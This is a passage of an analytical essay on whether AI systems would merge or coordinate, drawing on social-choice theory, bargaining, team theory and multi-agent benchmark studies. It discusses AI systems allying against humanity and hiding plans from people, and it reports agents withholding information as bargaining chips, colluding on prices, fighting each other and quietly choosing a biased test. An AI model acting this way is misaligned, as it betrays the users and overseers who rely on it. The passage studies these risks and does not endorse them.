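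The reply is strongest for questions that evidence can settle quickly, such as tomorrow's weather. It is weaker for questions that two AI systems might have to decide before they have much evidence, such as which of them would win a war or how fast each would improve.

### Averaging the beliefs as well

Another reply is that a group should not always do what its members unanimously want. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and he prefers to fight. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

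Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that such a group combines its members' beliefs in a weighted sum, just as it combines their utilities. If the two gentlemen have equal weight, the group gives each a 50% chance of winning and assigns an average utility of −2 to either man's victory, so it refuses the duel.

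Dai's 2008 proposal also combined beliefs and utilities this way. With equal weights, a robot built on this plan would give rain a 50% chance and cut the cake in half. It would be a single agent in the full sense, with one set of beliefs and one set of goals. But Alice and Bob would each expect a utility of 20 from it, compared with 27 from another robot they could have had. Two expected utility maximisers given that choice would both reject Dai's version.

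Both prefer the weather plan, but it gives them a total of 30 whatever the true chance of rain, while the even split gives them 40. At least one of them would therefore do worse on average under the weather plan, though neither expects to. When beliefs differ, a group may have to choose between the plan its members all prefer and the plan that a single well-informed owner would choose.

Averaging causes a further problem if the group has to learn. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives a version of the duel with three possible situations: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The group's average probabilities are 50%, 10% and 40%. Then everyone learns that the second gentleman does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its own probabilities, the first two become 83% and 17%. But if the two men update separately and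 the group averages again, it gets 72% and 28%. The first calculation implies that the group should fight, and the second implies that it should not.

Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group avoids such conflicts only if it combines its members' probabilities by multiplying them, each raised to a suitable exponent, instead of adding them. The makers of a merged successor could also avoid the conflict by averaging their beliefs once, when they build it, and letting it learn as a single agent from then on. Its later beliefs would still depend on whether its makers merged before or after the news, so one of them might have a reason to delay.

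### Bargaining over the weights

Agents that agree about every probability still have to choose the weights. Suppose A and B have 100 tonnes of steel and each values x tonnes at √x, so that each extra tonne is worth a little less than the last. A successor that gives them equal weights will divide the steel 50–50. One that gives A a weight of 2/3 will give A 80 tonnes and B 20, so A and B have 30 tonnes at stake when they argue over these two weights. Both successors are efficient, and so is one that gives B no weight at all. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights to use.

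They can't settle the matter by agreeing to weight their utilities equally, because a utility function has no natural unit. If A doubled every number on its scale, the new numbers would describe the same preferences, but a successor that added the two scores would give A 80 tonnes instead of 50. The agents would need a rule for comparing their scales, and each would favour the rule that gave it more.

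Weights are also an unreliable way to describe a compromise. If each agent valued every tonne equally, a successor that gave A a weight of 0.51 and B a weight of 0.49 would give A all the steel, since each tonne would score slightly more if it went to A. With equal weights, every division would score the same. To get a 60–40 split, the agents would have to write it into the successor's instructions or, as Critch suggests for cases like this, adjust the utility functions slightly.

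Each agent will also refuse a merger that gives it less than it could get alone, so the successor has to give each side a share within the same bargaining range as a peace settlement. Private information about the costs of war can make these talks fail too. Critch similarly points out that a player may exaggerate how well it could do without a deal to get a higher weight. If the agents bind themselves to incompatible weights, they will not build a successor.

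Merging does solve the problem of keeping a deal. If the two sides in the two-harvests example merged before A became stronger, the successor would own both harvests, and there would be no stronger side to demand more. The two sides would need one successful handover instead of a promise kept for years.

The handover has its own risks, since either side might sabotage the successor or keep something back. The agents could reduce these risks by building the successor at a site both can inspect and transferring their property in small steps, so that neither would gain much by cheating at any one step. But once the transfer was complete, neither could recover its property if the successor turned out to have the wrong goal.

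### Who merges with whom

When there are more than two agents, they also have to decide who joins. Suppose A, B and C can divide 100 units in any way that two of them agree on. A and B might agree on 50 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A 60 and keep 40. A and C are both better off, so the new split replaces the old one. B, who now has nothing, can offer C 50 and keep 50, which makes both of them better off. A can respond with another offer, and so on.

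No split can end this process. In any division, at least one player has something, and the other two can both gain by taking that player's share and dividing it between them. Two players can overturn even an equal three-way split by taking half each. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on for all its own members, so this game has an empty core.

More intelligent players would find better offers faster, but there would always be a better offer to find. They could stop the process with a binding agreement, and a merger would be the most binding kind. If A and B merged before C could make an offer, their successor would control two of the three votes and C's offer would come too late. Each player would therefore have a reason to hurry into the first merger. This resembles a commitment race, and it could lead them to merge before checking each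 other carefully.

Every division in this game hands out all 100 units, so the players would waste something only if they fought over the division or spent resources on bargaining. But the game weakens Dai's conclusion that a whole society of AI systems would merge voluntarily. If two of them can take everything from the third, they may have no reason to invite it into the merger, and the third may have a reason to attack before they finish merging. A world of AI systems could still end up with a singleton, but perhaps only after some of them had lost a war.

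### Would AI systems side with each other against people?

The majority game doesn't by itself support Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligences will make deals with each other and leave people out. Suppose the players are two AI systems and humanity, and any two could overpower the third. If the AI systems agree to take 50 each, humanity can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. A system that wants only paperclips has no loyalty to another that wants only staples, so it should accept the better offer.

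The claim depends on deals between AI systems being more reliable than deals with people. One possible reason is that AI systems may be able to verify each other's commitments. If the first system thinks there is only an 80% chance that people will keep their promise, and it would get nothing otherwise, an offer of 60 is worth 48 to it, less than the 50 it has. People would have to offer more than 62.5. If it thought the chance was 50% or less, even an offer of all 100 would be worth no more than the 50 it has.

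Thane Ruthenis argues for such an alliance in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023). In the essay's scenario, people have built several AGI systems without making sure that any shares human values, and hope to play them off against each other. Systems capable enough to specify their own values exactly could plan to build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of those values. People could not join this plan, because they would not know how to specify their own values or check whether a successor had them. If they had known how, they could have built a trustworthy system to begin with. One of the systems could teach them, but then it would have to share the gains with another party.

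Ruthenis also gives a version that doesn't depend on reading code. A member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to exploit the hostility between two colonial powers by offering to help one against the other. But the powers share a history and talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. Both work out the tribe's plan, the rival makes the other power a better offer, and the two agree to divide the territory. In terms of the majority game, the AI systems win because they can make ten offers to each other in the time people take to make one.

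The story is invented, and real colonial history is more mixed. Britain and France fought each other in North America with Native American allies. Those alliances often benefited both the European powers and their allies while the fighting lasted, but many of the allied nations later lost their land. This fits the argument about verification better than the argument about speed, because the Native American nations could get offers but could not make the European powers honour them later.

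The assumption that AI systems would verify each other better than people could may also be wrong. Neural networks are hard for anyone to verify, and people would often be better placed than a rival system to inspect one. The developer holds the weights, can run the system thousands of times in invented situations and may control the computers it needs. People could also make their own promises easier to trust, for example by giving an AI system property that courts would protect. These advantages would shrink if AI systems became much better than people at analysing networks, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Ruthenis have in mind.

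A reader who replied to Ruthenis objected to the assumption that every AI system would be equally indifferent to people. Some might be partly aligned, and the human values they shared might make them natural members of a coalition centred on humanity. The others might then form an opposing coalition with little in common except an enemy, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. In the majority game, a partly aligned system would count some of humanity's share as its own gain. If it valued each unit that people received at half a unit of its own, an offer of 60 that left people with 40 would be worth 80 to it.

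The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that varied AI systems would cooperate by default. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make collusion difficult by using systems with different designs and training, and by limiting what they remember and communicate. This is most plausible for systems that answer questions or check designs one at a time. These limits would be harder to maintain for agents that run for months and negotiate with each other as part of their work.

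The ability to coordinate comes in degrees, and AI systems will probably acquire it gradually. If so, people should see control becoming more concentrated before all the systems merge into a single agent, and could respond while they still had some power. Systems that coordinate only somewhat better than people do might also still gain more from trade and law than from conflict. But people might not respond, because each in a series of small mergers could look harmless or profitable, as company mergers often do, and AI systems that expected people to object would have a reason to hide their plans.

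AI systems might also be more concerned about each other than about people. In strategy games with several human players, the weaker players often join forces against the leader because they foresee that the leader will otherwise defeat them one by one. AI systems of similar strength could hold each other back in the same way, which would leave several powers instead of one. However, the world's second to tenth most powerful countries have seldom united against the first. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, suggests that outcomes with several AI powers are likely to be safer for humanity. That would depend on whether the rival powers needed anything from people. If each AI system could defeat humanity alone, people's support would no longer be worth seeking.

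Kokotajlo's example of the feuding conquistadors is a reason not to rely on such rivalry. Later colonial powers were rivals too, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without inviting any African rulers. Thirty years later, many of these governments were at war with each other. They had never merged or adopted a common goal, yet an agreement on one subject was enough to do great harm to the people it excluded.

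## A shared goal with divided information

AI systems that merged into one successor would share a goal, but if the successor ran in many places at once, its parts would still observe different things and sometimes have to act before they could compare observations. A team of agents with a common task has the same problem. Even if every member is rational and wants only what is best for the group, the team can do worse than a single agent with all the members' information.

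### A game that teammates cannot always win

The CHSH game is named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Two teammates, A and B, sit in separate rooms. A referee tosses a coin for each of them and tells each player only their own result, as a 0 or a 1. Each then answers 0 or 1. They win by giving different answers if both tosses came up 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise. They can agree on any plan beforehand but cannot communicate once the game starts.

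A single agent that saw both tosses would always win. If both tosses were 1, it could answer 0 for one player and 1 for the other. Otherwise, it could answer 0 for both.

The teammates' plan must specify four answers. Let a₀ and a₁ be A's answers when its own toss is 0 or 1, and define b₀ and b₁ the same way for B.

| A's toss | B's toss | To win, they need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a₀ = b₀ |
| 0 | 1 | a₀ = b₁ |
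| 1 | 0 | a₁ = b₀ |
| 1 | 1 | a₁ ≠ b₁ |

Winning in the first three rows requires all four answers to be equal, which contradicts the last row. Every plan therefore loses in at least one of the four cases, and since the cases are equally likely, no plan wins more than 75% of the time. Always answering 0 wins exactly 75% of the time. Choosing a plan at random doesn't help, because each plan wins at most 75% of the time.

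More intelligence wouldn't help either, nor would being copies of each other. A already knows from the plan what B does with each result, and reading B's code wouldn't reveal which result B got. Teammates who shared quantum-entangled particles could win about 85% of the time.

When teammates follow the best plan, they do worse than the single agent only because their information is divided. This is not a coordination failure, because they could not have reached a better result together with the information they had. The claim that AI systems could act as one agent is therefore incomplete without a description of what that agent could see.

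### Team theory

Economists have studied this gap since the 1950s. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who set out team theory in a 1972 book, defined a team as a group whose members share one objective but act on different information. Economists use the theory to work out what rule each member should follow, given what that member can observe, and the value to the team of giving its members more information.

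Suppose a win in the CHSH game is worth 100, so the teammates average 75 without communicating. If A can tell B its result, they can win every time if A always answers 0 and B answers 1 only when both results are 1. Sending a message in every game is worthwhile if each message costs less than 25. But A can save money by staying silent when its result is 0, provided B knows that silence means 0. A then sends a message in only half the games, so messages are worthwhile if each costs less than 50.

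The best plan for a team therefore covers how its members should act, what they should say, and what they should infer when they hear nothing.

### Why planning for a team is harder

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000), asked how much harder it is to plan for a team than for one agent. In their model, a situation changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the agents' actions, and the agents earn rewards as it does. The planner must determine whether any plan earns at least a given total on average. The table compares their result with what theorists already knew about one agent. A "fast" method runs in time that is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

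| Who acts | What they see | How hard the planning is |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole situation | A fast method exists |
| One agent | Part of the situation | Known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case |
| Two or more agents | A different part each | No fast method can exist, and exact methods probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case |

The result in the last row is unusual because it does not depend on an unproven assumption. Most results about hard problems show only that a fast method would be very surprising. Theorists likewise expected that no fast method exists for one agent with a partial view, but they had not proved it.

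A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a set of probabilities and choose the best action based on them, without considering what it would have done if it had seen something else. A team member does have to consider this. For example, in the CHSH game, A's best answer to a 0 depends on how B would answer a 0 or a 1, and B's best answers also depend on how A would have answered a 1, so the planner has to choose all the answers together.

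The proof uses a similar but much larger game. Two agents each see a random position on a square grid and name a type of tile for it. If the positions are next to each other, the two tiles must fit together, and if the positions are the same, the tiles must match. An agent that saw both positions would need to find only two suitable tiles. But two agents that see one position each can be sure to avoid mistakes only if they share a correct tiling of the entire grid. If each coordinate has 20 binary digits, the grid is more than a million squares wide.

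The theorem already assumes that one planner writes the instructions for every agent, so merging the planners would not remove the difficulty. However, the theorem describes the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identified easier kinds of team problem, including some that a planner can solve exactly in polynomial time. An intelligent planner might also quickly find a good plan for a hard problem, even if it could not find the best one.

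### What communication restores and what it costs

If the agents shared every observation immediately, everything any of them saw would be common knowledge. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the team's problem would then become a single agent's problem again. Yet Goldman and Zilberstein found that communication did not make any of the kinds of problem they studied easier in the worst case. The two findings are compatible if sending a message reduces the team's reward, because the planner must then also decide when each agent should send one, based only on what that agent has seen.

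Communication takes time. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, two robots pushing a box may have to stop pushing to signal to each other. Faster hardware can reduce delays but not eliminate them, since a radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars.

Communication also takes attention. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, and a hundred agents form 4,950. If ten agents divide up a thousand documents and then send each other everything they have read, each still has to read all thousand, so dividing the work saves no reading.

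Sending only the relevant information greatly reduces how much a model has to read. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, compared giving a model one relevant fact about a software project with giving it the whole project. The fact took about 155 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), while the project took up to 280,000, more than the smaller of two models could take in at once. But whoever sends the fact has to know which one the other agent needs. That takes skill, which helps explain many of the failures described below.

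To separate the effects of skill from those of divided information, we can compare a team's results to what perfectly rational teammates would have achieved with the same observations and means of communication. Divided information explains any shortfall the rational teammates would still have had. The rest of the team's shortfall comes from poor skill, or from agents not really sharing the goal.

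### Agents that don't ask

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested whether groups of AI agents could pool what they knew. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people during a flood. All four know the same seven facts, which make a town and a city look like better choices than a hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to the city, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two facts are about a burning truck and the tunnel to the town. The agents need to combine these facts to see that they should choose the hill.

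Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups that could talk for several rounds chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Perfectly rational teammates would have done almost as well as the single agents, since each could have listed everything it knew. The agents used facts well once someone had mentioned them, but they seldom asked what others might know, and they settled on the answer that the shared facts suggested. Nobody had told them that their information differed, which makes the mistake easier to understand. A simple set of rules for the discussion improved the results substantially.

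People have the same weakness. In three tasks that Li and colleagues used to check their method, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) found that models differ greatly in whether their agents volunteer information. The agents could coordinate only through a shared memory store, and nobody told them to use it for that. Agents running GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 runs, while agents running one of Google's Pro models never did. In the main experiment, the models differed mostly in whether their agents wrote anything in the store, and agents never succeeded together without coordinating.

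### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI teamwork on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents had to add one feature each to the same software. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping parts of the code. Each agent saw only the description of its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code, though the two could send messages at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

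On average, pairs succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that did both jobs. The drop was larger for the leading models. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent alone. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The researchers read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

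| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | An agent was told what its partner would add, then worked as if that code would not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised a check at certain lines and reported it finished, but the code was missing |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

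Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but pairs that could communicate were not significantly more successful than pairs that could not. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines, especially when the first message contained a plan. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure that the two pieces of code work together. One pair divided up the lines successfully and still failed because the agents never discussed what values their code should use.

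The single agent had more information, since it saw both descriptions and all the changes. But two rational agents could have sent each other their descriptions in the first message. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human programmers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three out of ten. Dividing the work therefore cannot account for most of the agents' failures. The later version also lists trouble with version control, the software that programmers use to combine their changes, as a cause of failure.

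Muku created a case in which the missing information was decisive. One agent changed a program so that it recorded an amount of money in cents instead of dollars, under a new name. Another agent, working on a separate copy, wrote code that used the old name. The two changes merged without conflict, but the combined program didn't work. This happened in all 15 attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 and all five with each of two other models. Greater intelligence would not have helped, because the second agent could not see the change. A vague warning that a colleague might be editing something didn't help either.

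When the agents received a plan for the change in advance, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5-Codex succeeded every time, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three attempts out of five. Missing information therefore fully explained the failures of the two stronger models, but Haiku's failures were also partly due to limited skill. The experiment was small, and Muku specified by hand who would change what, which a real team would have to work out for itself.

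Teams can also learn to supply the missing information themselves. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents that keep running into the same problem propose a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared part of the code. Once the team approves the rule, the software enforces it. On 47 CooperBench tasks, using the same model throughout, one agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13 and a pair using this system solved 28. Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the 652 original tasks to be broken, so the exact scores in the first study may be unreliable. Still, the results on the 47 tasks suggest that working in pairs did reduce performance and that this loss was avoidable.

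### Help that costs nothing

The agents in these experiments mostly seemed to be trying to help but doing it badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents would help at all when they lost nothing by it. Ten agents running the same model each had tasks that required pieces of information held by others. A public list showed who held which pieces. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked without penalty, and their instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue. The best policy was to ask for whatever was missing, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it was ready. A program that did this completed 204 tasks in twenty rounds.

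To find out why models fell short of this, the researchers also ran versions in which software either made all the requests or answered all of them. Agents that do badly when the software makes the requests are failing to share, and agents that do badly when it answers them are failing to ask or to finish their tasks. The table gives results for six of the eight models as a percentage of the program's score.

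| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it received every piece it asked for, so it understood the task. Its agents' private notes suggest that they withheld information deliberately. They explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining in about 39% of the notes, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". When the researchers paid agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about 100 tasks.

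The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs, but its score fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. It may have had trouble handling the large number of automatic requests.

Divided information explains very little of these losses, because they are measured against a program that faced the same division. The result for o3 also shows that agents given the same instruction don't necessarily share a goal. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have been indifferent between sharing and withholding, and o3 behaved more like that agent than like one trying to maximise the group's revenue. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones might behave differently.

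### When a team does better than one agent

A team can beat a single agent when the work is too much for one agent and splits into mostly independent parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team. It covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task (180 in the first version). It gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each team member had fewer.

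The largest gain was in financial analysis, where teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than single agents. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on the business. A single agent could have consulted all the same sources, but it worked through them one at a time and covered too few.

The largest loss was in a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where agents working separately scored 70% lower than a single agent. To make a stone wall, one agent could look up the recipe, arrange the materials and craft the wall in three turns. In a team with a coordinator, one agent was assigned to look up the recipe, another to check materials that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Each step depended on the one before, so the extra agents mainly added messages.

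The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with an average change of −0.3% across all teams and tasks. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since in one set of computer tasks single agents succeeded 34% of the time and adding a coordinator still made results worse.

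Du and colleagues found a clearer advantage for teams on larger software projects. A single agent fully met 8% of the groups of requirements, while a team of eight with enforced rules met 20%. The team used about twice as many tokens as the single agent, so part of the gain may have come from doing more work. A looser team of eight met 16% but used 13 times as many tokens as the single agent.

AI agents can also do well when they can't share all their information. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that coding agents averaged up to 21.93 points out of 25 playing with copies of themselves, compared with 17.5 for the best earlier system based on language models. Specialised learning systems scored higher under the same rules, so the hidden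 cards were not the only reason the coding agents lost points.

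## Whether more capable models coordinate better

Teams of AI agents often fail because the agents lack skill, for example when none of them asks a teammate for a missing fact. Skill tends to improve with each generation of models, so coordination might improve too. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher on average in every kind of team they tried, but these models also scored higher when working alone, so the higher team scores don't show that coordination improved. A more informative test is whether a team's loss in performance, compared with one agent doing the whole job, shrinks as models improve.

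### The cost of splitting a task

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with 32 kinds of puzzle that models can usually solve alone. Two copies of a model each got half the information and could talk for up to 50 exchanges. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half their solo score when they worked in pairs. More capable models lost less, but even the best scored lower in pairs than alone.

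The pairs often failed because of how they talked. Agents stated facts that neither had been given, didn't ask for information they lacked, answered before combining the two halves, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Adding an instruction for each of these four faults recovered about 38% of the loss.

This is fairly direct evidence that capability helps, but other studies did not find this pattern. In CooperBench, the leading models lost more from working in pairs than the others did. Sinishaw and colleagues found that a model's size did not predict how well its copies coordinated without talking. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports the same for open-weight models, even within a single model family. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano coordinated in 45 of 49 runs and Claude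 Haiku 4.5 in all 40, but the newer and larger Claude Sonnet 5 coordinated in only 2 of 50. The two Claude models ran at different effort settings, which may explain part of the gap between them.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, used about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations to test the rule of thumb from Kim and colleagues that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They compared a single agent with a team of agents in which one talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons, including two in which the rule predicted that it would do better. The average loss was 28 percentage points. Yang and Shi could not tell whether the loss depended on capability. A better-designed team might also have lost less, because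 the agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the database tools.

### Swarms that search and swarms that build

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares several generations of Claude models in larger groups. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They had the same instructions, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each searching its own part of the code.

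When both ran on Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the swarm found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the directories the independent agents had been told to search, and inside those directories Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the methods complemented each other. Agents in the swarm built their own tools and began to specialise, which Anthropic expects to become more valuable. A swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, but Mythos Preview's lead could come from better individual work as much as from better teamwork.

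Programmers building one product can easily break each other's code, whereas an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic therefore had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms were told only to form teams, some received a list of roles, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. How the swarms were organised made little difference, and all the games were bad.

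The models differed in how they combined their work. Agents proposed changes to the shared code by opening pull requests. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but they avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, merged a large share of its pull requests while also doing a lot of shared work.

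Keeping to separate files can be sensible, since the agents then need to tell each other less. It works less well when a project's parts depend on one another, as they do in a game. Sonnet is not Anthropic's most capable line of models, so Sonnet 5's success suggests that something other than general capability was involved.

### Many agents with the same idea

Copies of a model can make the same choice when they need to make different ones, and this happened repeatedly in Anthropic's experiments. In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In several runs, agents that could write fiction on any subject titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of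 program. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents that all make the same demand on a limited resource can bring a system down. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This probably happened partly because each agent had more reason to send frequent requests if the others did. But the agents were also so similar that none held back. Similarly, in Mori and Johnson's study, groups of larger models overloaded a shared resource more often than groups of smaller ones.

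Similarity did not help the agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma either. Even though they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, so they lost the benefit of cooperating. Copies following functional decision theory would have cooperated if they had expected their choices to match.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though this would depend on their instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. It expects deployed agents to vary more than these agents did, because they will have different histories and developers. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

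The agents had much less trouble coordinating on prices. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, so cutting off communication, an obvious safeguard, was not enough to prevent collusion.

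### Deciding whom to believe

Anthropic also tested whether groups could combine scattered facts, much as Li and colleagues did with the flood task. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were divided among them.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the better option in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, so discussion left the other models' groups worse off than guessing. Even the Mythos 5 groups fell short of single agents that had all the facts, which were right nearly every time.

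Agents may also fail to give enough weight to the member who knows most. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams had less trouble recognising the expert than using the expert's knowledge. Teams tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and did so more as they grew. This averaging also made them harder for a hostile member to mislead.

A group therefore can't solve the problem just by trusting its members more. Anthropic tested the risk of trusting too much by giving an agent reports from four sources and having it make a series of decisions, such as which route to take. One source sometimes lied, and the agent could notice this only because the reports overlapped. Newer models did better. As the source lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy on the routes, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A model that had only become more trusting would have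 been better at pooling facts but worse at spotting lies. Mythos 5 did well at both, so its judgement about whom to trust has probably improved.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

The clearest difference between generations came from a conflict that Anthropic modelled on something it had seen in actual use. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and recorded how the conflict ended.

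All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and retaliated. But with Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent winning by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Some others ended because all but one agent gave up.

Mythos Preview only partly fits this pattern of steady progress, because its agents often won by force before they looked for a peaceful solution. Anthropic concludes that a model's willingness to cooperate is separate from its ability to carry out tasks, and that a more capable model can also resort to force more quickly.

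In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest that the fastest version of the program would win. The agent working in Rust privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave way. Clifton's objection to settling disputes by lottery applies here too, because nothing seems to have bound the losers to accept the result. An agent that cared only about its original orders might have carried on fighting. The losers probably accepted the result because of values or habits they had acquired in training. In doing so, two of the three agents gave up what their users had asked for. In many other truces, the agents asked a person to step in.

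Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence" or from aligning each agent well on its own. It argues that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but was not disposed to act on this unless prompted.

The results for Mythos 5 seem to contradict this conclusion but don't refute it, because successive models differ in training as well as capability, and comparing them cannot separate the two. A LessWrong post about the study, also called *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the question of whether the improvement emerged on its own or Anthropic deliberately trained for it. If Anthropic did, developers can teach coordination but cannot assume that it will come with intelligence. Mythos Preview's readiness to use force and Sonnet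 5's success at sharing code fit this explanation better than the idea that coordination simply follows capability.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

In most of these experiments, all the agents had the same task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four settings, teams in which each user had a separate agent did worse than a single agent serving every user.

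The table gives the two Claude models' results in three settings. Scores for the computing budget and the software release are percentages of the best achievable value, and scores for the clinic are success rates.

| What the users share | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| A queue for a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
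| A clinic's calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, users placed a group food order or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

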